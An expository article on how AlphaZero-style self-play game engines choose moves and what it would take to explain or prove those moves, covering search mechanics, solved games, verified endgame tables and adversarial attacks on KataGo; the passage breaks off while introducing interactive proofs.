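# Whether a self-play game-playing system could explain its solutions to humans and prove them

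## How a self-play system chooses a move, and what "explain" can ask of it

A self-play game-playing system is a program that learns a game such as chess or Go by playing against copies of itself, starting from the rules and random moves, without any human games. The best known is AlphaZero, which the London company DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with a single algorithm, while its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had learned only Go. Such programs play better than any person, but they output only a move and an estimate of who is winning. Whether one could also explain its move, or prove it right, depends on how it chooses the move and on what the person asking means by "explain", which can mean several things.

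### From a position to a move

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a position $s$ and computes

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move. The value $v$ is a single number that estimates the result of the game for the player to move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). For chess, the input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids that encode the current position, the seven before it, castling rights and a few counters. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe a network with twenty layers of 16,384 numbers each, so a single evaluation of a single position produces some 330,000 intermediate numbers.

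The policy alone could already supply a move: take the one with the highest probability. The tree search improves on that by trying moves and replies. For every move $a$ from every position in its tree, it stores the prior $P_a$, which is the policy's probability for the move, the number of visits $N_a$, and the mean value $Q_a$ of the positions evaluated so far below that move. One visit runs like this:

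1. From the position on the board, the search follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position, and its policy supplies the priors for the moves that lead on from there. If the game has ended, the rules give the exact result instead.
3. The search passes the value back along the path. Each move on the path gains a visit and a new mean. The sign flips at every ply (one move by one player), since what is good for White is bad for Black.

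Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the formula for the score in step 1. If $T$ is the total number of visits to all the moves from a position, the score of move $a$ is

$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+N_a}.$$

$Q$ draws the search towards moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the search has visited less often. The prior scales the bonus, so at equal visit counts a move with prior 0.3 gets three times as much as a move with prior 0.1. The denominator shrinks the bonus each time the search visits the move. The square root is of the total visits to all the moves, so a move's bonus slowly grows back while the search visits other moves. The constant $c$ sets how much weight exploration gets relative to results. As visits accumulate, the values replace the priors as the main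 influence on where the search goes.

When its time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest $Q$, the estimate of quality. This is because one lucky evaluation can give a move a high $Q$, but a move builds up many visits only if its $Q$ stays high as the visits accumulate.

### Eight visits by hand

In this example, a position has three candidate moves, A, B and C. The policy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $c$ is 1. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, a short guide by the team behind an open chess engine, gives two conventions needed to start the search. First, AlphaZero treats an unvisited move as having a $Q$ of 0, the value of a draw. Second, the total $T$ under the square root counts visits to the parent position, including its own first evaluation, so the bonus isn't zero at the start. The values in the last column are invented and are given from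 the point of view of the player choosing the move.

| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Search goes to | Value that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B | +0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B | +0.20 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.22 | B | +0.36 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.24 | B | +0.24 |
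| 7 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 | B | +0.30 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.28 | A | −0.10 |

A leads at first only because of its prior. On visit 2 its score is $0.10 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{2}/2 = 0.52$, still the highest, so the search goes one ply deeper, into a reply by the opponent, and gets a bad value that lowers A's mean to −0.10. On visit 3, B is still unvisited, and its bonus of $0.3 \times \sqrt{3} = 0.52$ is enough to overtake A. B then does well for five visits while its bonus shrinks. By visit 8, A's bonus has grown enough that the search tries A again, but the result changes nothing.

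At the end, A has 3 visits and a mean of −0.10, B has 5 visits and a mean of +0.30, and C has no visits. The program plays B, although the policy initially ranked A higher. C has no visits because its prior of 0.1 was too low to attract one of the eight, not because the search found anything wrong with it.

Real searches differ mainly in size. AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training and evaluated about 60,000 positions per second in match play. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) shows snapshots of one such search, taken at intervals from a hundred visits to a million. Each snapshot gives the ten most visited positions and their estimated values. The search looked into the pawn move c6, but the program eventually played another pawn move, d5. A reader can see the visits shift from c6 to d5 but has to work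 out from the boards why d5 is better.

### Training

The network begins with random parameters, so at first both its outputs are noise. The system plays a game against itself and runs a search before every move. For each position it records the share of visits that each move received, written $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and at the end of the game it adds the result $z$. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define as

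$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

(with $\lambda$ here in place of their $c$). The squared term pulls the value towards the actual result, the middle term pulls the policy towards the visit shares, and the last term penalises large parameters. In the example above, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is (0.375, 0.625, 0). The middle term is 0.94 for the old policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and reaches its minimum of 0.66 when the policy equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. So training shifts probability from A to B, the next search starts from better priors, and the cycle repeats. Training for chess took about nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Some randomness in the priors and in the choice of move keeps the self-play games varied.

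Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes the policy as something trained to bypass the computationally demanding search. This is a drawback for anyone who wants reasons, because the policy learns the search's result, as the share of visits each move received, but not the lines of play that led to it. AlphaGo Zero also keeps only the part of the search tree below the move it played and discards the rest after each move, including everything the search found about the alternatives.

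### What the numbers amount to

When the program chooses a move, it holds priors, visit counts, means, a tree of positions and many network activations. None of this is an explanation in words or a proof, even when the move is the best one available. Most of the values in the tree are estimates by the network, and only finished games have exact results. $Q$ is also an average over the replies the search tried, while a proof that a move wins has to hold against the opponent's best reply, however few visits that reply received. Some moves, like C, may get no visits. The search can't visit every position in chess, since there are about $10^{47}$ of them according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games.

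Averaging is a deliberate choice. Older chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and carries a single value up from the bottom of the tree, along with any large error in that value. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging lets the network's errors cancel out over a large tree. That is a good reason to expect strong play over many games, but it guarantees nothing about any particular position.

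### Three engines and a rating scale

Much of the evidence on explanation comes from programs other than AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open chess engine that follows AlphaZero's methods. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, its developers distribute the training over many computers, and since 2022 its network has been a transformer, the type behind large language models.

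KataGo does the same for Go. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. To make training more efficient, Wu gave the network extra outputs that predict the final score and the eventual owner of each point on the board. Ownership predictions help show which part of the board the network misjudged, which a loss alone doesn't reveal. For a person, an ownership map is also a little closer to a reason than a single number is, since it indicates where a player stands to gain or lose, but it is still an estimate. KataGo's training games also relied on a version of Benson's algorithm, which can prove that some areas of a Go board are safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row.

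People often judge chess moves by checking them against Stockfish, a leading chess engine. AlphaZero played the 2016 version in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. That version computed its basic evaluation as a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as material, mobility and king safety, so a person could see which features favoured White. Stockfish's developers introduced a neural evaluation in 2020.

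Researchers compare the strength of such programs on the Elo scale. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, its expected score per game is $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and at 3,055 when it played the policy's top move. Much of the strength clearly lies in the search, although the score the formula gives for the network alone against the full system, about one point in 200,000 games, shouldn't be taken literally. An account of the network alone can therefore miss what made a move good. McGrath and colleagues, who looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, acknowledge that they studied the "intuitive" side of its play and left the search aside.

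### Three requests in one word

Suppose White has a king on h1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and pawns on g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on b2, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. The program, playing White, moves its queen to g8, next to the Black king, where the rook can take it, and someone watching asks why.

One good answer is that Black has no choice. The king cannot take the queen, because the knight guards g8, so the rook has to. Then the knight moves to f7 and gives checkmate, because Black's own pieces occupy all three squares around the king and nothing can capture the knight. This answer is a justification, meaning grounds for believing that the move is right, regardless of how it was chosen.

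Someone who studies the program may instead want a causal account of what inside the system produced the move. In an example with invented numbers, the policy gave the queen move a prior of only 0.02, since giving away a queen is usually a blunder, and the early visits went elsewhere. Eventually a few visits followed this line and reached the checkmate, which the rules score as exactly 1. The move's mean value then rose sharply, and the search visited it much more often. A different network might have given the move a prior of 0.9 from the start, so that the search hardly mattered. The move and its justification would be the same in both cases, but the causal accounts would have little in common.

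A chess student, by contrast, wants to learn to find similar moves in other positions, and teaching is communication that gives the student this ability. For example, a teacher might describe the pattern players call a smothered mate: "When a king is boxed in by its own pieces, look for a knight check, and for a sacrifice that fills the last free square." This advice does not establish that the queen move works here, because the advice would be the same if a Black bishop covered f7 and the move failed. It also leaves out what the program computed.

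Teaching depends on the learner as well as the system, and a self-play system can learn different things from people, in a different order. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that Go players had not known. It understood ladders only late in its training, although human beginners meet these long capturing sequences almost at once.

Two of these requests have their own standards. The strictest form of justification is a certificate, an object that lets a checker confirm a claim without repeating the search that found it. The short line above is a certificate that anyone who knows the rules of chess can check, even a weak player. It is so short because Black has only one legal reply to the queen move. When the opponent has several legal replies, a certificate must answer each one, so the principal variation, the single line of best play that an engine predicts, is not enough. In formal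 mathematics, where some systems now train on proofs much as AlphaZero trains on games, the certificate is a proof that a program checks step by step.

A causal account must be faithful, meaning that its stated reasons are the ones that actually produced the output. McGrath and colleagues contrast explanations that reflect a model's computation with "some alternative rationalisation". For example, a commentary program might attribute the queen move to a calculation ending in mate, when the policy had in fact given the move a probability of 0.9 before any search began. The comment would describe the board correctly but not how the system chose the move. "The policy gave it 0.9" would be faithful, but it would not convince a sceptical opponent that the position was lost.

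### One request met, the others not

An endgame tablebase is a computed table of the result under perfect play for every position with few pieces. A program that plays from one can back its move with an exact result, and the complete causal explanation for the move is that the program looked the position up. That explanation teaches a student almost nothing about how to play positions outside the table.

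A full log of AlphaZero's arithmetic would be as faithful as a causal account can get. But the log for one training move with 800 evaluations would contain roughly 260 million activations, and nobody could learn chess from it or use it to check that the move wins. A usable causal account has to leave out nearly all of that, and its faithfulness then depends on what it keeps.

Leela's chess network sometimes chooses a wrong move for which there is a fairly good causal account. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested the network without search on puzzles that have one clearly winning line. They collected 8,648 positions in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. In 45.6% of these, the winning line ended in checkmate. The network shifted towards safe play in its last layers, and in about two thirds of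 the cases it replaced the solution with a quiet move. To test whether this shift was the cause, the researchers altered the network's internal activity to weaken its preference for safety, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. They did not identify the exact mechanism, but the intervention is much better evidence of the cause than a correlation would be.

None of this justifies the quiet move. In 97% of these positions, the network's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move its policy chose. With enough search, the full engine finds the solutions again.

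The preference behind these errors matches the standard advice that beginners should keep their king safe. That advice helps people play better, though it doesn't prove any single move correct or describe how any engine works internally. It is misleading in these puzzles, where the right move is usually a sacrifice.

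## What it takes to prove that a move wins

A solution to a one-player puzzle is its own proof, because carrying it out shows whether it works. If someone claims that a list of twenty turns will solve a scrambled Rubik's Cube, anyone can make the turns and look at the cube. The check takes twenty steps, however long the search took, and the checker doesn't need to know how the solver works. The list is a certificate that the cube can be solved in twenty turns, although it doesn't show that no shorter solution exists.

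The opponent chooses half the moves in a game, so a certificate that a move wins must include an answer to every possible reply. It is usually much longer than the single line that was enough for the queen sacrifice on g8.

### A reply to every reply

Suppose an engine announces a mate in five. White will make five moves and Black four in between. If Black has 30 legal replies at each of those four turns, the game can go $30^4 = 810{,}000$ ways, and the principal variation is one of them. The announcement is true only if White can give mate by the fifth move in all 810,000.

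A certificate for this mate has to list one White move for every position that can arise with White to move, for a total of $1 + 30 + 900 + 27{,}000 + 810{,}000 = 837{,}931$ moves. The checker confirms that each listed move is legal, that the list covers all of Black's legal replies, and that every line ends in checkmate. A computer can do this almost at once, while a person who spent ten seconds on each line would need 281 eight-hour days.

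Finding the mate can take far more work than checking it. If White also has about 30 legal moves each time, trying everything over nine plies means $30^9$ lines, or about 20 trillion. The certificate is smaller because it contains only one move for White at each turn. Real mates in five are usually much smaller, since checks leave Black few replies and different move orders often reach the same position. But the certificate grows exponentially with the length of the mate. At 30 replies a turn, the certificate for a mate in ten would have about 20 trillion lines.

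Researchers who solve games call such a certificate a solution tree. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a tree with two kinds of position. At an OR-node, the winner is to move, and one winning move is enough. At an AND-node, the opponent is to move, and every legal reply must lead to a win for the winner. Every branch ends in a finished game that the winner has won. If a single reply is missing at an AND-node, the tree doesn't prove that the starting position is a win. Proving a draw takes two trees, one showing that White can avoid losing and one showing the same for Black.

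An example from Go shows that a single line of play can omit a reply that changes the result. Go players place stones on the intersections of a grid and capture a connected chain by occupying every empty point next to it. In 2009 two researchers reported that Black wins by all 28 points on a 4×7 board, and they published a line of best play. Their program used a special rule for repeated positions. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, replayed the line under a stricter rule, positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Every move was still legal, and Black still won all 28 points. But after Black's 25th move, White had a better reply than the published one, which reduced Black's margin to 3. With best play from the start under superko, Black wins by only 12 points. So a proof also depends on the exact rules,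 including rules that matter in very few games.

### Knowing who wins without knowing how

A game can be solved at three standard levels. It is ultra-weakly solved if the result under perfect play is known, weakly solved if a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position is also known, and strongly solved if an optimal strategy is known from every legal position. If the opponent blunders, a weak solution that guarantees a draw may still only draw, without showing how to win.

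The game of Hex shows how far apart the result and the strategy can be. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) gives the classic argument that the first player wins, known as strategy stealing. It rests on two lemmas: an extra stone of your own never hurts you, and Hex cannot end in a draw. The argument then runs as follows:

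1. The game is finite and has no draws, so one of the players has a winning strategy.
2. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's strategy from there on.
3. If that strategy ever calls for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player places a stone somewhere else and ignores that one instead. The extra stone does no harm.
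4. So the first player wins too. Both players cannot win, so the supposition was false, and the winning strategy belongs to the first player.

This is a complete proof for the 11×11 board, and a person can learn it in a few minutes, but it doesn't give a winning move. The stone in step 2 can't be taken as one, because everything after it relies on a strategy that does not exist.

The same argument works in Chomp, which starts from a rectangle of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Suppose the first player takes only the bottom-right square. If this doesn't win, the opponent has a winning reply. But that reply would also have removed the bottom-right square, so the first player could have opened with it and won. A winning first move therefore exists on every board larger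 than one square, but the argument doesn't show which move it is.

Someone who asks a self-play system to justify a move needs at least a weak solution of the position after the move, which neither argument provides.

### How checkers was solved

The largest well-known example of a weak solution is checkers on the 8×8 board, which has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced that perfect play leads to a draw. Their project began in 1989, long before self-play networks, and used more than 200 processors at its peak. Storing the result of every position would have taken about $10^{18}$ bytes even with excellent compression, and searching forward from the start would have meant visiting about $10^{21}$ positions even under very optimistic assumptions. The team therefore combined a forward search from the start with results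 worked out backward from the end of the game.

The researchers who solved checkers worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the exact result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. They compressed the results for these 39 trillion positions into 237 gigabytes. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so games reach ten pieces fairly quickly.

A program called the manager worked forwards from the starting position, storing the growing proof tree and choosing which positions to work on next. It used proof-number search, a method designed for proving results. Each unsolved position has a proof number, a lower bound on how many more positions the search must resolve to prove that it is a win. When the side trying to win is to move, the proof number is the smallest of the next positions' proof numbers, since one winning move is enough. When the opponent is to move, it is the sum of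 those numbers, since every reply needs an answer. Suppose one candidate move leaves the opponent two replies and another leaves thirty, with nothing yet known about any of them. The proof numbers after these moves are 2 and 30, so the search tries the more forcing move first, even if an experienced player would prefer the other.

The manager sent positions to solver programs. Each solver first ran Chinook, the team's championship-level checkers program, for about 15 seconds. If that proved nothing, it ran a proof-number search for up to 100 seconds. Often the solver could return only Chinook's estimate. The manager treated any estimate above a threshold as a win and finished a provisional proof on that basis. It then repeatedly raised the threshold and repaired the proof until only proven results counted. This is a sensible use of a strong player's judgement, because the estimates guide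 the work but none of them remains in the finished proof.

The team needed to solve 19 of the roughly 300 three-ply openings. Seven of these begin with the same first move for Black, and solving them showed that this move draws. Solving the other twelve showed that Black can't do better with any other first move, which takes less work than finding exact results.

The forward search covered roughly $10^{14}$ positions, but the stored proof tree has only about $10^7$. After the researchers removed the positions the proof didn't need, 3.3 million were left. A tree that followed every line into the endgame tables would have filled many tens of terabytes, so they stored only the top. When a user follows a line past the stored part, the solver recomputes the rest in about two minutes. Because the stored tree is not a full certificate, a sceptic has to either trust the solver and the tables or recompute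 their results. At two minutes a position, checking all 3.3 million on a single computer of the time could have taken about twelve years.

Schaeffer and colleagues verified results as they went, checked them for consistency, and had some computations repeated independently. They compared the main lines with published human analysis and found mistakes only in the human work. They also argued that an error 40 plies deep would almost certainly not change the final result, since it would have to carry through 40 successive choices of the best move. They expected some people to remain unconvinced, as some mathematicians had been by the computer proof of the four-colour theorem.

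The argument about deep errors is plausible, but it relies on probability, which is unusual in a defence of a proof. Kharma and Schintke later tested something similar for Go by deliberately making their solver accept wrong results. They reversed the winner of a stored proof 28,623 times, and the final answer changed once. Another 62,260 errors, in which the solver reused a proof where it might not apply, changed nothing. These results support the checkers team's intuition, at least in another game with another solver, but they also show that one bad entry can occasionally change the final answer.

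### Tables and strategies that a computer has verified

Endgame tablebases for chess go further than the checkers proof, as they contain a strong solution for every position they cover. Their builders work backwards from checkmate by a method called retrograde analysis:

1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces, and mark the checkmates as lost for the side to move.
2. Mark a position as won if some move from it leads to a position already marked as lost.
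3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move from it leads to a position already marked as won.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The positions left over are draws.

A capture leads to a position in a smaller table, so the smaller tables are built first. Steps 2 and 3 apply the rules for OR-nodes and AND-nodes to all positions at once. For chess, such tables cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

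If a table also stores the number of moves to mate, a verifier can check it one entry at a time. A position marked as a win in ten must have a move to a position where the opponent loses in nine, and so on down to checkmate. The checkers tables store only win, loss or draw, so comparing entries this way isn't enough to verify them. A ring of positions could be marked alternately as won and lost, with each mark consistent with the next, even though play could go around the ring forever.

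A table could still be wrong if the program that built it has a bug, for example because its programmer misunderstood a rule of chess. To rule this out, Hurd (2005), in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, built tables inside HOL4, a proof assistant. Hurd wrote the laws of chess as logical definitions and did the backward construction in the prover, so each finished table is a theorem derived from those laws. A separate tool stored the large sets of positions compactly. The method covered all four-piece endgames without pawns, far short of what ordinary table builders could do at the time.

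This approach leaves much less software to trust. As Hurd explains in *Formally Verified Endgame Tables*, only a small core of the prover can create a theorem, and it does so by applying the basic rules of logic. Bugs elsewhere in the prover can make a proof fail but can't make a false statement pass as a theorem. Readers still have to agree that the definitions describe chess, but these are short compared with any endgame table.

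An endgame proof can also cover a strategy written as a few rules. *Proving Correctness of a KRK Chess Endgame Strategy by SAT-based Constraint Solving* (Maliković and Janičić, 2013) examines a concise strategy, which a person can follow, for winning with king and rook against a lone king. It expresses the strategy's correctness as a large formula of propositional logic. Such a formula can describe a counterexample, such as a position in which the strategy gives away the rook, and a solver then shows that no arrangement of the pieces satisfies it. A follow-up with Marić, *Proving Correctness of a KRK Chess Endgame Strategy by using Isabelle/HOL and Z3* (2015), gives a machine-checked proof of total correctness, which means that the strategy always reaches its goal in a finite number of moves. An automatic solver built into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL proved all the central properties.

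A later proof covers the same ending on an $n \times n$ board for every $n$ above 3. No table could cover them all, because there are infinitely many boards. The rules are also short enough to teach, so in this case explaining why the moves win is nearly the same as teaching someone to play them. But king and rook against king is one of the simplest endings, and the proof doesn't settle whether people can learn anything from the larger tables.

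An exhaustive check can also verify a neural network's play if the game is small enough. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks whose weights people set by hand instead of by training. On six small games, the researchers compared the network's play with an exact solver at every position, which amounts to a strong solution. On standard boards, they couldn't check every position, so they had only statistical evidence.

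### Why a strong estimate is not a proof

A proof that a move wins has to cover every reply, including replies that AlphaZero would never have chosen in self-play. AlphaZero's value output is an estimate learned from positions that arose in self-play, mostly between two good players. That estimate can be extremely well informed, and if it puts White's chances at 0.98, most people would be right to bet on White, but it doesn't prove that White wins.

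We can measure how much this matters in solved games. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style systems on Connect Four and Chomp, then compared their moves with those of exact solvers. In 60 test games of Connect Four, 78.5% of the moves were optimal, but every game contained a mistake, and the first typically came within the first few plies. In Chomp, the system found the right move 47.4% of the time on a 10×11 board and did much better on square boards.

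The Connect Four figure may count a slow but certain win as a mistake, because the solver gives faster wins a higher score. Some of the errors are real, though, since the exact result swings between winning, drawn and losing in the sample game that Kong and colleagues trace. The results also come from the group's own training runs, and a larger run might do better. The researchers improved the results by adding the exact solver's preferred moves to the training. The system then played all 60 games of 10×11 Chomp perfectly, but it still played no perfect game of Connect Four. This remedy is unavailable for a game that nobody has solved.

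Much stronger programs have larger failures. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports on an attacker trained solely to beat KataGo, the Go engine described earlier. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, and meanwhile surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps evaluating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker won all 1,048 games against a KataGo network playing without search, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. A person who learned the method could also beat KataGo without a computer's help.

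Searching deeply enough to play far above human strength did not correct KataGo's estimate that the ring was safe, because the policy and the value that guide the search can both be wrong about the same ring. A proof that the ring was safe would have needed an answer to the attacker's moves, and trying to construct one would have shown that no answer existed.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. The original attacker then won only 118 of 2,000 games when the new network played without search, and none of 400 when it used 600 visits per move. But the researchers trained the attacker further, and it beat the updated network too, with the ring now in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. It won one of these games when KataGo used 100,000 visits per move.

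In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, and most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring. This is surprising because Go's rules are fixed and the defender can generate as many practice games as it needs. The result suggests that training can make a value estimate more reliable without ever making it a guarantee, since an opponent can search for positions where the estimate fails.

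### Training networks to find short proofs

A network that can't be trusted to judge a position can still help a solver prove that a move wins, by suggesting which move to try first. A bad suggestion only slows the solver down, because a position doesn't count as won until the search has proved it. Kharma and Schintke note that the small learned model that orders their own solver's search would lead to the same results with any weights.

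An ordinary AlphaZero network, however, is not ideal for this job. Its training rewards a win in five moves and a win in fifty equally, although the second may take vastly more work to prove. It is also least accurate after poor replies by the losing side, where a solver spends most of its time. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work, for example, in which adding two meaningless stones was enough to spoil such networks' evaluations.

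A group at Academia Sinica in Taiwan and its collaborators have therefore changed what the network learns. In *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games*, Shih et al. (2022) modified AlphaZero's training to reward quicker wins and added a search that ignores irrelevant parts of the board. They tested the resulting program on life-and-death problems, which are Go puzzles about whether a group of stones can survive. It solved 68 of 106 problems from a Go professional's book, while the best earlier program solved 11.

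*AlphaZero-Based Proof Cost Network to Aid Game Solving* (Wu et al., 2022) replaces AlphaZero's value estimate with a prediction, on a logarithmic scale, of how many positions a solver would have to examine to prove a win. Suppose move A looks 95% likely to win but would take ten million positions to prove, while move B looks 85% likely to win and would take ten thousand. A solver should start with B, even though a player should choose A. On problems from 15×15 Gomoku (five in a row) and 9×9 killall-Go, solvers using this network solved more problems than solvers using AlphaZero's.

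In killall-Go, Black starts with two stones and must capture everything White plays, while White wins by making a single group that survives. Many experts think that White wins on a 7×7 board. Wu and colleagues set out to prove this for 16 positions that arise after three moves. One program managed the overall proof tree and gave smaller jobs to a set of workers, and a proof-cost network guided both. They kept training the network during the proof on practice games that started from the positions being searched, so it became more accurate on those positions. It could lose accuracy on positions already solved without harming the proof, because the proof tree stored those results.

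| | Fixed network | Network trained during the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Positions examined, all 16 openings | 62.1 billion | 13.5 billion |
| Total time on nine graphics processors | 11.8 days | 2.8 days |
| Time for the opening with the largest speed-up | 39.5 hours | 6.2 hours |

In one position from that last opening, the original policy gave move A a probability of 0.416 and move B 0.133. The solver with the fixed network examined 1.48 billion positions below A. The other solver also began with A, but soon switched to B and solved the position after examining 136 million. The extra training didn't help on the easiest openings, and neither solver found a proof within a day for some of Black's other replies.

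The solvers also shorten their proofs with relevance zones, which are parts of the board that contain everything a winning strategy depends on. A single answer covers any opposing move outside the zone. If White can make a living group in one corner whatever Black does elsewhere, the proof needs no separate branch for each move elsewhere. In *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) shrank the zones by solving each position repeatedly, each time with one more point that the proof could not depend on. Across 10,000 killall-Go positions, the average zone fell from 26.5 to 22.8 of the board's 49 points. In their most extreme example, the zone shrank from the entire board to the lower-left corner.

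Both proofs of the claim are correct, but a person would find the second far easier to understand, because it amounts to saying that White lives in the corner. The solver had no built-in preference for the second proof until the researchers added one.

Anyone can download the killall-Go proofs from Academia Sinica's project page and walk through them by clicking on a board. At each position the viewer shows the network's estimates, whether the solver proved a win, and where it skipped a move because of a relevance zone or a stored result. A reader who doubts a line can follow it to its end, but has to trust or reproduce the solver's reasoning for the skipped moves.

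### The largest boards so far

The full game of 7×7 killall-Go was still unsolved in October 2025, when Lin and colleagues published their work. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) solved 42 new starting positions of Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game of joining dots. In 2023 a researcher claimed to have weakly solved Othello as a draw, but others have disputed the claim. Chess is still far from being solved.

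For ordinary Go, Kharma and Schintke hold the current records. Their solver, Sanko, proved in 16 minutes on six processor threads that Black wins the entire 5×5 board under superko. The previous program needed over five hours, though on slower hardware. Sanko also found the values of 23 other boards under superko, 11 of which nobody had solved under any rules. The largest have 30 intersections. With best play, Black wins by 4 points on 5×6 and by 8 on 3×10. To show that the margin on 3×10 is exactly 8, Sanko had to prove that Black wins when White receives 7.5 extra points and that White wins with 8.5.

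Very little of this speed comes from learning. Sanko's learned model cuts the search by a factor of about 4.7 compared with no guidance, while a theorem about when a stored proof remains valid cuts it by a factor of nearly 6,000. Under superko, a move can be legal after one sequence of moves and illegal after another, so a proof found along one path may fail on a different one. Kharma and Schintke noticed that, apart from two side conditions, only the positions that the winner has to create matter. If one of those has already occurred, the winner's move is illegal and the proof fails, whereas an illegal move for the loser only leaves the loser with one option fewer.

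Sanko's results matched those of slower, simpler solvers in all of about 78,000 comparisons, and its source code and exact commands are public, unlike those of earlier solutions of empty Go boards. But it does not produce certificates that a separate program could check. Such a certificate would have to record how each part of the proof depends on the moves that led to it, and nobody has worked out how to do this. For now, a sceptic has to run the search again, which takes from a few seconds to more than a day per board on one of the team's machines. The team estimates that a first solution of 6×6 would take about 50 days.

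## Convincing a judge who cannot read the whole proof

The certificate for the mate in five is far too long for a person to check, but a person can check one line of it in seconds, and sometimes one line is enough to settle a dispute about the mate. Suppose the claimant, the program that announced the mate, plays White, and a second program, the challenger, chooses Black's replies. The judge only needs to know the rules. The game lasts at most nine plies, and the claimant wins the dispute if White gives mate by then.

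If the announcement is true, a claimant that knows the right moves wins whatever the challenger does. If it is false, the challenger, playing Black, can escape whatever White plays, provided it finds the right replies. So when both sides play well, a single line has the same result as the whole tree, and the judge does not need to check the other 809,999 lines.

The method fails if the challenger is weak. Suppose the claimant's plan has one hole, a sequence of four Black replies that avoids the mate. A challenger that picks replies at random finds it once in 810,000 games on average. The judge would need to watch about 2.4 million games to have a 95% chance of seeing the hole, which is more work than reading every line. The record of one game is therefore not a certificate, because anyone who reads it later has to trust that the challenger was strong and trying to win, while the full list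 of moves requires no such trust.

### What a judge with little time can settle

Complexity theory gives exact limits on what such exchanges can settle. A polynomial-time judge does work that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size $n$, such as $n^3$. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Searching a game to a limited depth is an example, since the computer only has to remember the current line of play.

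In an interactive proof, the older form of the theory, a powerful prover makes a claim with no challenger to dispute it. A weaker verifier asks the prover questions, usually chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts the two conditions the theory rests on. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can get a false claim accepted except with a small probability. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that the problems with such proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE.

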